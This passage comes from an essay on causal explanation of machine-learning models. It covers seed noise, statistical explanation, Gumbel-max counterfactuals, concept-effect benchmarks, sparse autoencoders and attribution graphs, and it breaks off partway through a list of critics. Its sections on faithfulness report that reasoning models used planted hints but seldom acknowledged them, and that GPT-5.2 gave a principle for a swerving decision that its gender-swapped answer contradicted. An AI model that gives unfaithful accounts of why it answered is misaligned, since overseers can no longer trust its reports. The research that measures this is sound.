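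Random seeds also make it hard to tell how one training example affects a model's output. Two ResNet-50 networks trained on the same pictures with different seeds give different outputs about 16% of the time. If a developer removes one picture, retrains and gets a different output, the seed may be responsible. Fixing the seed does not solve this, since removing one picture can change the make-up of the batches that follow.

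The developer can instead compare averages over many seeds. But if a certain output appears in 84% of training runs with an example and 83% without it, the developer needs about 11,000 runs of each kind to measure the difference with a standard error of half a percentage point. The result would also be an answer on Pearl's middle rung. It would show how the example affects the chance of the output over all runs, but not whether the example changed the output in the run that produced the model in use.

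A language model learns from so many documents that nearly all of them have effects far smaller than one percentage point. In many cases, then, very many examples each contributed slightly to an output, and most were not necessary for it. Only the pattern they form together remains informative, and describing that pattern gives a statistical explanation.

### When probabilities explain

In the 1960s the philosopher Carl Hempel developed inductive-statistical explanation, an argument from a statistical law and facts about a case to a conclusion that is highly probable but not certain. For example, nearly all patients with a streptococcal infection recover if they take penicillin, and this patient had the infection and took penicillin, so her recovery was to be expected.

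The difficulty is choosing the population. If the patient's strain resists penicillin, recovery was unlikely, even though the original law is still true. Hempel therefore required the narrowest class that accounts for all the relevant facts known about the case. Suppose new loan applicants vary more than the old ones did, and model A refuses 95% of those with an income of 30. Income alone is too broad a class to explain a refusal, because model A refuses none of these applicants who have savings of 40 or more. Once the class specifies both income and savings, the probability is either 0 or 1, and the explanation becomes model A's rule.

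High probability is also not enough for an explanation. Predicting a storm from a falling barometer fits Hempel's pattern but doesn't explain the storm. For this reason, many philosophers concluded that statistics explain an event only to the extent that they indicate its causes.

Marc Lange argued in 2013 that some explanations are "really statistical" and do not work by describing causes. His central example is regression to the mean. Suppose ability and luck contribute equally to the variation in exam scores. Students who scored 10 points above average on one exam will then score, on average, only 5 points above it on the next. Nothing has to make them worse, because high scorers were on average both able and lucky, and the luck does not carry over. The same explanation would apply if a developer trained 50 networks, kept the one that did best on a small test, and found that it did less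 well on the next test.

Even if luck is only a name for causes nobody has listed, such as a good night's sleep, listing them would add little to the explanation of the pattern. The drop would occur whatever those causes were, as long as the two scores were imperfectly correlated. Lange seems right about the group, but for one student whose score fell from 90 to 70 because she had flu, the general explanation leaves out what she wants to know.

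### Likely and unlikely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) report a similar pattern in a language model. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted 13 places along the alphabet. Although the same rule works for any message, GPT-4 decoded 51% correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When the task was to reverse a list of words, its accuracy fell from 97% for probable answers to 53% for improbable ones.

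McCoy and colleagues had predicted this from what the models were trained to do, which is to predict text. By Bayes' rule, the best guess at an output is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

With a cipher, only one output fits the input, so how probable that output is in general should not matter. It starts to matter when the model's decoding is slightly uncertain. Suppose the correct sentence fits the coded message nine times as well as some wrong sentence, but the wrong one is 20 times as common in ordinary text. The wrong sentence is then more probable, by 20 to 9. GPT-4's mistakes often looked like this. With a rarer shift of 12, it decoded a remark about something not exactly planned from the beginning as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

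The argument applies to any system that predicts text well but not perfectly, whatever happens inside it, so it does not depend on GPT-4 computing these two probabilities. In this respect it resembles regression to the mean. Uncertain answers drift towards common text much as uncertain scores drift towards the average. However, the argument is not purely statistical in Lange's sense, because it also depends on the causal claim that training on text gave the model this tendency.

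*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) found that GPT-4's success at shift ciphers depended on how probable the answer was, how often the particular shift occurs on the internet, and how many steps each letter required.

These results no longer reflect what models can do. Later models reason at length before they answer, which reduced the effect but did not at first remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated the cipher test with OpenAI's o1-preview. The model decoded 92% of messages when the answers were most probable and 47% when they were least probable. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable. On some tasks, such as forming acronyms, accuracy was near 100% on both common and rare versions, and only the extra tokens showed that the rare version was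 harder.

Tests on models from 2026 are less direct, and they point in different directions:

- In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with it. The two Claude models made no mistakes either way. At that level there is hardly any room for an effect of probability.
- *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models up to GPT-5.6 on Dutch word puzzles. Success correlated with how common the answer was (0.34 to 0.45) and much less with how common the clues were on average (0.05 to 0.19). McCoy and colleagues had likewise predicted that the probability of the output would matter more than that of the input. But a puzzle has no mechanical rule for finding the answer, and common words may simply be easier to think of.
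- Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, first asked models a question without its picture, then added a picture that contradicted their answer. GPT-5.5 kept the wrong answer in 26% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 30%. In a smaller open model, reasoning step by step made this more common, not less.

The tendency seems to persist when a model is uncertain about a task, and newer models seem to be uncertain about far fewer of these simple tasks.

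This explanation does not cover every odd failure on a simple task. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro often made mistakes when copying long strings of two symbols. They built strings of 1,000 symbols by repeating a short block and flipping some symbols at random. The models copied less accurately when more of the blocks stayed intact, even though regular strings are easier to predict and a simple rule that likelier text is easier would suggest better accuracy. Wen and colleagues propose that the model finds its place by looking for an earlier stretch that resembles what it has just written, and that repeated blocks offer many false matches.

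### What this tells a user about one answer

A statistical explanation can show users which answers to check before relying on them. Because a model tends to replace unusual correct text with ordinary wrong text, users have more reason to check its transcription of an unusual name or its copy of a strange figure than an answer that should be an ordinary sentence. Fluency doesn't show that the result is correct, since the wrong text may also be fluent.

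The explanation is much weaker after a mistake. McCoy and colleagues made their improbable sentences by replacing words in 100 ordinary ones and then shuffling the result, so each has an ordinary counterpart. If we treat the percentages as counts, GPT-4 decoded 51 ordinary sentences but only 13 improbable ones, failing on the other 87. It therefore decoded the ordinary sentence and failed on its improbable counterpart in at least 38 pairs and at most 51, or between 44% and 59% of the 87 failures. In the other failures, GPT-4 also got the ordinary sentence wrong, so the improbable wording did not make the difference.

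A user cannot tell from the two overall percentages which kind of failure they have met. They can find out more by encoding an ordinary sentence of the same length and giving it to the same model. If the model decodes that sentence correctly, the wording probably mattered, though the two messages differ in every letter, so something else about them could be responsible. To learn at which step the model went wrong, someone would have to intervene while it was processing the original message.

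## Counterfactuals for models that generate text

Running model A once on changed data shows what it would have decided. A language model's reply also depends on the random draw of each token, so if someone edits a prompt and the reply changes, the cause may be the edit or the new draws.

### The same draw under an edited prompt

Suppose a model answers a question "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" otherwise. The program running the model draws a random number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if the number is below 0.6. It draws 0.55, so the answer is "yes". For a slightly edited prompt, the probability of "yes" is 0.5. Would the answer have been "no" if the model had been given the edited prompt instead?

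Suppose a program answers "yes" whenever a random draw between 0 and 1 is below the probability of "yes", which is 0.6 for the original prompt and 0.5 for the edited one. A draw of 0.55 then gives "yes" to the original prompt and "no" to the edited one. Another program might treat the original prompt the same way but answer "yes" to the edited prompt on draws of 0.5 and above, so a draw of 0.55 gives "yes" to both. Both programs answer "yes" to the original prompt 60% of the time and to the edited prompt 50% of the time, so nobody can tell them apart by running the prompts, however often. Yet of the draws that gave "yes" to the original prompt, five in six also give "yes" to the edited prompt under the first program, and only one in six under the second.

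The counterfactual is therefore not identifiable, meaning that the evidence is consistent with more than one answer. Experiments on prompts provide evidence about interventions, the second rung of Pearl's ladder of causation, but this question is on the third rung, counterfactuals.

The problem disappears if the developer sets the temperature, which controls how random the draws are, to zero, because the program then always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, a developer could look up how the program turns draws into tokens. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) describes a standard method, in which the program lists the tokens in a fixed order, adds up their probabilities until the total exceeds the draw, and picks the last token added. The counterfactual then depends on the order of the list, which does little to explain the reply.

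### The Gumbel-max construction

The Gumbel-max construction avoids this dependence by giving every token its own random number. The program computes a score for each token t,

score(t) = log p_t + g_t, where g_t = −log(−log u_t)

and picks the token with the highest score. Here p_t is the token's probability and u_t is a separate draw between 0 and 1. The numbers g_t follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, which ensures that the program picks each token with exactly probability p_t. To compute a counterfactual, one keeps every g_t and changes only the probabilities.

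Suppose g is 0.2 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no". Under the original prompt, "yes" scores −0.51 + 0.2 = −0.31 and "no" scores −0.92 + 0.5 = −0.42, so the answer is "yes". Under the edited prompt, both logarithms are −0.69, so "yes" scores −0.49, "no" scores −0.19, and the answer is "no".

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) proves that this construction has a property called counterfactual stability. If the program picked token i, the counterfactual can be another token j only if

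p′_j / p_j > p′_i / p_i

where p′ is the probability after the edit. In the example, the probability of "no" rises by a factor of 1.25 and that of "yes" falls, so a "yes" can become a "no" but a "no" cannot become a "yes". With two possible answers, this settles the matter: five in six "yes" answers would have stayed the same.

With three or more tokens, stability alone does not determine the counterfactual probabilities. In an example Beckers takes from earlier work, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the program picks B. After the edit, the probabilities are 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Seeing B gives no information about A versus C, so one would expect A in 40% of cases and C in 60%. Gumbel-max gives 35% and 65%, and other constructions that satisfy stability can give different figures.

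Singling out Gumbel-max requires a further assumption. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) borrow one that the psychologist Louis Thurstone used in 1927 to describe human choices. It assumes that each option has a fixed value plus independent noise from a common distribution, and that the option with the highest total is chosen. If a language model chooses tokens this way, the noise has to be Gumbel noise. Ravfogel and colleagues defend the assumption mainly by precedent, and nothing in a trained network makes it true.

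A developer can make Thurstone's assumption true, however. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) built a program that picks tokens by Gumbel-max and saves the state of its random number generator, so its counterfactuals are facts about a program that actually ran. Ravfogel and colleagues work with texts whose noise nobody saved, so they infer it. They draw a winning score for each token in the text and lower scores for all its rivals, then subtract the log probabilities to get the noise. All their results depend on Thurstone's assumption.

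### What reusing the noise has revealed

Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to look for side effects of changes to a model. One change was an edit to GPT2-XL, an early language model, meant to make it place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. The researchers took 500 texts that began with the opening words of Wikipedia sentences and asked how each would have read if the edited model had written it with the same noise. A perfectly precise edit would have left almost all of the texts unchanged, but the counterfactual texts differed from the originals by an edit distance of 10–15%. The other changes the researchers tested, such as steering a model towards writing about women, were less precise.

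They also examined 75 texts that mentioned both the Louvre and Paris. In the counterfactual versions, 54.6% put the Louvre in Rome and 45.4% still put it in Paris. Other details often changed too. In one text, the Louvre's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian and the date from 1308 to 1108. This happens partly because each token depends on the ones before it, so one early difference can lead to many later ones.

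Chatzi and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they changed a captain's name from Lyra to Maeve in a story generated by Llama 3 8B. The new story diverged from the original after a few words when the model used fresh sampling noise, and stayed identical for longer when it reused the original noise. Even with the original noise, Lyra loses everything she loves, whereas Maeve is reunited with a lost sailor.

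Researchers also had the model invent people for a census, then changed each person's sex and regenerated the rest with the same noise. Most men's incomes would have stayed the same or fallen if they had been women, and most women's would have stayed the same or risen if they had been men. The invented men and women had equal median incomes, so comparing the medians would not have revealed this. An ordinary rerun with the sex changed would estimate the average effect just as well, but claims about how many individuals gain or lose require the original noise.

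### Whether to keep the noise at all

Beckers thinks one should run the edited prompt with new random numbers. On this view, the chance that the edited prompt would have given "yes" is 0.5, whatever the original answer was. He argues that the details of the random number generator are irrelevant to what people mean by the model. If the computer's clock seeds the generator, "what if the prompt had been different?" and "what if the prompt had been different and it had been Wednesday?" would have unrelated answers. He also points out that Gumbel-max favours counterfactuals close to the original reply, while someone looking for a counterfactual explanation wants a small edit that produces a very different reply.

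His proposal also has a drawback. Suppose an edit only adds a space and leaves the probability of "yes" at 0.6. Rerunning the prompt gives "no" 40% of the time, which could easily be mistaken for an effect of the space. It is safer to report the probability of "yes" before and after the edit, since doing so requires no assumption about the noise. If nobody saved the noise, we can only give a range for the probability that a phrase in a prompt caused a particular past reply. In the yes-or-no example, the probability that the edit would have changed the answer is between one in six and five in six.

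Reusing the noise can also favor the same token when its meaning has changed. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi et al., 2025) describes a game in which a model meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If it had met a lion instead, option 2 would have meant facing the lion. Gumbel-max still makes option 2 more likely with the lion because the token is the same. The paper's method instead preserves a description of the action, such as "cautious", and then picks an option that fits it.

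The method was tested on 250 biographies that GPT2-XL had written, after steering the model from men towards women. The person's most probable profession changed in 4% of cases with this method and 40% with Gumbel-max. But the method was designed to favour the original profession, so it is unsuitable for an auditor who wants to know whether changing a person's gender changes their profession.

### Changing one concept in a text

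An auditor may want to know whether an applicant's gender affected how a model rated her personal statement. The text has no separate entry for gender that the auditor could change. The auditor can easily replace "she" with "he", but the statement may also mention a girls' school and maternity leave. If those details stay in, the rating may change because the text is odd rather than because of gender. Removing them also changes the applicant's education and work history.

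Researchers define a concept's effect for one text as the model's output when the text is edited to change that concept, minus its output for the original text. If a model gives a statement a 0.70 probability of being "qualified" and the edited version 0.62, the effect is −0.08. Researchers can then test any method for estimating how much each concept mattered by comparing its estimates with these effects.

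CEBaB, a 2022 benchmark, tests explanation methods on restaurant reviews that people rewrote to change one concept at a time. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) report that many popular methods did no better on CEBaB than a simple baseline. They also criticise the benchmark for its short texts, for covering only four concepts, and for relying on human rewriting, which only approximates the text that would have existed if the concept had been different.

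Their own benchmark starts from structural causal models they wrote for job applications, disease symptoms and violence against nurses. In the job data, gender affects education and work experience, which affect how qualified the applicant is. GPT-4o turns the variables' values into a text of about 300 words, using a template and an invented persona. To change a concept, the researchers keep the template, persona and all the noise fixed, recompute everything that depends on the concept, and have GPT-4o write the text again at temperature zero.

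Changing an applicant's gender can also change their education, and this counts as part of gender's effect. This is appropriate for measuring gender's total influence, but an auditor who asks whether the model treats equally qualified men and women differently would have to hold education and experience fixed.

The table shows average results across five models. A perfect method would have an error of 0 and put every pair of changes in the right order, while guessing would get roughly half the pairs right.

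| How the method estimates a concept's effect | Error | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a similar real text, using a network trained on the same task | 0.34 | 74% |
| Finds a real text with similar predicted concepts | 0.44 | 69% |
| Finds a real text with similar general meaning | 0.49 | 65% |
| Has a language model edit the text | 0.55 | 49% |
| Erases the concept from the activations (disease data only) | 0.65 | 46% |

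Editing by a language model had beaten matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that it did well there because human editors wrote the correct answers and language models are good at imitating them. In the new benchmark, the correct answers come from the same process as the texts available for matching, which may help the matching methods. A method's score thus depends partly on what the benchmark's designers count as the same text with one concept changed.

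Even the best method made mistakes that would matter to an auditor. Work experience, education and race had the largest effects on GPT-4o's ratings of job applicants, but this method listed age instead of race.

Toker and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4o reacts unusually little to race, gender and age, probably because of training after the initial fitting to text, but their figures are less clear. In the violence data, GPT-4o reacted to race more strongly than the other four models did, and in the disease data it also reacted least to general weakness, which is not a demographic concept.

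### Whether a model's own explanation predicts its answers

A language model will explain its own replies if asked. The explanation is also generated text, and it may sound convincing without being faithful. One test is whether the explanation helps an observer predict how the model will answer related questions.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models this way, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A model read, for example, a description of a patient, judged whether the patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a real patient who differed in at most two details, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

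gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains ranged from 11% to 37% depending on the model, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Explanations are informative, but they leave most of the predictors' mistakes uncorrected. Some of these mistakes may be unavoidable, since each model answered each question only once and chance may have affected the answer.

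In 5–15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. When asked whether a car should swerve, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve, letting four men die rather than four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, including stronger models. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged access to themselves. A simpler possibility is that what a model has learned shapes both its explanation and its later answers. If it has learned that age matters a great deal in heart disease, its explanation and its answer about the next patient can agree without the model having observed anything about how it reached its first answer.

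The results also depend on the task. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that explanations helped people predict how a model would summarise news, but needed much more improvement when the model gave medical suggestions.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in replies to real users' prompts and searched for its causes by editing the prompts. They sampled 30 replies to each version, which makes it much less likely that a difference between versions is due to chance. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function, randomNum(max, min), in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers changed the input names to a and b, it made the mistake in only one of 30. The original names caused most of the errors, although they don't affect what the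 function computes.

They then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict which edits would change a behaviour. Three tools that describe a model's activations in words did not improve its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The researchers did not allow tools that intervene on the model, so the result is not evidence against those tools.

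### Asking a model for its own counterfactual

A user can also ask a model for the smallest edit to a question that would change the model's answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual test, in which the same model classifies a text, edits it to get the opposite label, and classifies the edited text. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) stresses that the last step needs a new conversation, because the model's earlier answer could bias its new one.

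In an example from *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), a model had to rewrite a word problem about the weight of a box so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to its new problem was 22, and the model itself answered 26, so its counterfactual failed. It would have passed if the model had answered 25, even though that answer is wrong, because the test is whether the counterfactual is true of the model's own behaviour.

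As in Wachter's method, the edit should be small and should change the label, but models often fail at one or the other. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) report that single-attempt methods often fail to change the label reliably. They balanced the two aims better by telling the model the result of each attempt and letting it revise. An edit found this way can be a good counterfactual explanation, but the model found it by trial and error rather than by knowing its own workings.

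### Planted cues and written reasoning

Researchers test whether the reasoning a model writes before it answers is faithful by planting a cue whose effect they can measure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version in which the prompt first states that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, always one the model did not give before. If the model switches to that answer, researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models used such hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of cases.

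*Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were much more faithful than similar models not trained to reason. That comparison used only one type of hint, which pushes a model toward agreeing with the user.

If a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the reasoning left out a cause of the answer. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer in 10% of runs without the hint and 40% with it. In up to a quarter of the hinted runs that end in this answer, the model might have given it anyway, and its reasoning would then not need to mention the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* notes that a model may also mention a hint it didn't rely on, if it brings the hint up only when checking a finished answer.

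Intervening on the reasoning can help with such cases, which searching it for a word cannot settle. Researchers have cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased it to see whether the answer changes. *Thought Branches* (2025) restarts the model from different points in its reasoning and compares the answers. If the hinted answer becomes much more likely after one particular sentence, the hint probably acted there. If the increase is gradual, the hint may have biased many small steps, none of which looks wrong by itself.

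Good results with planted hints may not carry over to ordinary questions, where nobody knows the cause beforehand. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points with planted hints but by only 2 points on more general questions. They had more success training models on thousands of their own prompt edits. These models became better at predicting which edits would change their behaviour, including in tests with planted hints that they had not trained on. Training models to explain their behaviour in free text gave mixed results.

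### Access to internal states

Researchers can test whether a model has access to its own internal states by changing one and asking the model about it. In concept injection, they add a pattern of activations that stands for a concept, such as a particular word, while the model processes something unrelated. They then ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. Because they added the pattern themselves, they know what a correct report would be. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from such experiments that current models have a limited ability to report on their internal states in some circumstances.

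The injected pattern may simply push the model towards talking about the concept. In an experiment described in *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers removed the pattern before asking the model about it, so that only its traces from earlier in the conversation remained. When the prompt also explained how a model might access its earlier states, the model detected 39.9% of injections, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Its answers also carried up to 1.66 bits of information (about half the maximum) about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, and a general disturbance could not explain this.

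These experiments are good evidence that models have some access to their internal states, but they tested only whether a model notices an injected concept. That is easier to verify than whether a model knows which internal state produced an answer.

Evidence from ordinary behaviour is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and that its success suggested it had access to information not available from its behaviour alone. Song and colleagues, by contrast, asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. Each model's probabilities matched its own answers no better than they matched other models' answers.

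## Which parts of a network can count as causes

Concept injection changes a whole pattern of activations. An investigator could instead change a single unit, or a quantity that a second program computes from many units. This choice limits what the investigator can claim, because Woodward defines a direct cause only relative to a set of variables.

Even model A can be described using different variables. Its score is 2 × income + savings, which equals 1.5 × total + 0.5 × gap, where the total is income plus savings and the gap is income minus savings. The applicant has a total of 50 and a gap of 10, so her score is still 80. Under the first description, an investigator can raise her income while holding her savings at 20. Under the second, raising the total by 10 while holding the gap fixed means raising income and savings by 5 each. Both descriptions support true causal claims, and no experiment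 on model A can show that only one is right. People prefer the first because the application form asks for income and savings, but no such form specifies which variables to use inside a language model.

### Neurons and directions

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds something to that list. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately, and researchers call its hidden units neurons. Neuron j computes its activation a_j from the residual stream and adds a_j × w_j back to it, where w_j is a list of weights that is the same for every prompt.

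Neurons are the easiest candidates for causes to identify, since they are already in the program. They are also better candidates than the total and the gap in model A, because a network applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, and applying it to sums and differences of neurons would give a different result. The residual stream has no natural division of this kind.

A direction is a weighted combination of activations. A researcher can find one for harmful requests by averaging the activations over many harmful prompts and subtracting the average over harmless ones. The result depends on the examples, and the researcher has to think of the concept first. Principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, can be found without choosing a concept. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports that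 in AlexNet, an early image classifier, principal components gave more complete and easier-to-understand explanations than neurons did.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, although researchers first hoped that each neuron would stand for only one. In the image classifier Inception v1, a single neuron responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In a small language model, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, but the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of them (1.7%).

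A causal claim about a polysemantic neuron can be true but of little use. If switching the neuron off stops the classifier from outputting "cat", the neuron was a cause of that output, but the investigator still cannot say whether it was responding to cats, cars or something the two have in common.

Superposition is one possible explanation for the polysemanticity observed in networks. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Suppose two neurons have to represent cats, cars and poetry. The network can use three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for cars and (−0.5, −0.87) for poetry. A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each neuron's activation by the corresponding number in that feature's direction and adding the results.

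If only cats are present, the readings are 1 for cats and −0.5 for each of the others. Setting the negative readings to zero then gives the right answer. If cats and cars are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each of the two features reads only 0.5. The scheme therefore works well when features seldom occur together, which is true of most concepts in most texts. But neither unit means anything by itself, so an investigator who studies units one at a time will find only mixtures of unrelated features.

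### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the right explanation, researchers need a way to recover the overlapping directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns the activations x into a longer list of numbers f, most of which are zero. Its decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

x̂ = W f + b

Each number in f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W is that feature's direction. Training makes this sum small:

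‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The function S penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Some versions add a third term that brings unused features back into use. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is strongest, often with a language model's help. To intervene on a feature, they add a positive or negative multiple of its direction to the activations.

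This sum does not depend on what the later layers do with x, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is present in the activations but does not affect the output.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether the features found by sparse autoencoders are a model's canonical units, by which they meant units that are unique, complete and impossible to divide further. They took eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger ones into smaller ones. If the reconstruction improved, the added feature carried information the smaller autoencoder had missed. If it got worse, the feature duplicated something already there. Larger autoencoders had features of both kinds, and the first kind showed that the smaller ones were incomplete.

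The larger autoencoders had a different fault, which was that some of their features combined several simpler ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder may learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A large one may learn nine, one for each combination, and use only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combined features even though they contain no new information. Leask and colleagues found such features by training another autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. For example, a feature for Einstein was decomposed into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

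Compound features can make a causal claim include something irrelevant. If the network names the colour of a blue square, removing the "blue square" feature will change the answer, even though the shape had nothing to do with it. As with the counterfactual that includes the applicant's shoe size, part of the reported cause had no effect on the outcome. A researcher with the smaller dictionary would have avoided this mistake, but might have missed some other cause that only the larger one contains. Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of size is subjective and advise trying several. Someone who wants a workable set of variables can accept this, but it rules out the idea that one autoencoder has found *the* features of the model.

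In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) examined another argument for these features, which is that people can interpret them. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each sampled feature, then used it to judge whether the feature was active on the marked tokens in a passage.

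In many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, although the gap was wider for small models. Both did far better than a control in which the same word produced different random numbers each time it occurred.

Features from random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. So the result does not show that trained features are illusory. Even a random network passes on which word it received, and a feature that tracks the word describes this correctly. But the fact that a feature is readable does not show that the network learned to compute it, let alone that the network uses it.

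### An attribution graph, step by step

A transcoder more closely imitates what a network does. It takes an MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output, again with few active features, so its features represent steps in a calculation. A cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Researchers can replace the neurons with these features and graph how the features affect one another on a single prompt.

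The best-known example is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". They wanted to know whether it had first identified the state.

1. They replaced the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features. By itself, this replacement picks the same next token as the real model only about half of the time.
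2. To make the replacement match on this prompt, they added the missing part of every MLP output back in as an error term. They also fixed the attention patterns at the values from the real run.
3. With those parts fixed, each feature's effect on the next is a simple product. A feature with activation 3 and a connecting weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5 to the feature it feeds. They calculated these products for all active features and removed the ones that mattered least.
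4. They grouped similar features by hand. One path in the graph ran from "Dallas" to "Texas", and another from "capital" to a group that promotes the names of capitals. The two met in a group that promotes "Austin". There was also a direct connection from "Dallas" to that last group, which skipped the state.
5. They went back to the real model and replaced the activity of the "Texas" features with that of "California" features from another prompt. The model answered "Sacramento".

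The last step, the swap, provides most of the evidence because it changes the model itself and gives the result one would expect if "Texas" were an intermediate step. The graph describes a replacement for the model, which might reach the same output by another route. Work on ordinary neurons provides some independent support. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied another model without using a transcoder and found small groups of neurons involved in the intermediate steps of similar questions. They also found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject.

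The graph represents whatever the transcoder failed to capture as an error term, which can affect other parts of the graph, but the graph cannot explain what produced it. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also cannot explain why the model used information from "Dallas" at the point where it needed the state. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the Dallas prompt.

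### The claim that networks are "already clean"

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, reopened the question of whether neurons can count as causes. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field, himself included, had misread the early evidence. He had helped discover the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, in which a network seemed to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons for later neurons to read out. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

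He blames the messy late layers of Inception v1 mainly on its design. After he retrained it with later architectural improvements, on the same data and at the same size, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He thinks much of the remaining apparent mixture comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call them unrelated. Cammarata similarly traces the neuron for cats and cars to a V shape that both have, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

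His estimate for modern language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, in which roughly 90% of neuron "poles" had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. These neurons' activations can be positive or negative, and a pole is one of the two signs. He adds that the figure depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. The second condition is a serious one, because almost any mixture counts as having one job under a loose enough notion of relatedness. The estimate therefore needs a test that does not rely on the investigator's sense of what belongs together.

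The critics whom MIT Technology Review interviewed or cited mostly disputed how much would follow. *Media Monitor* reports three of them:

- Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier.
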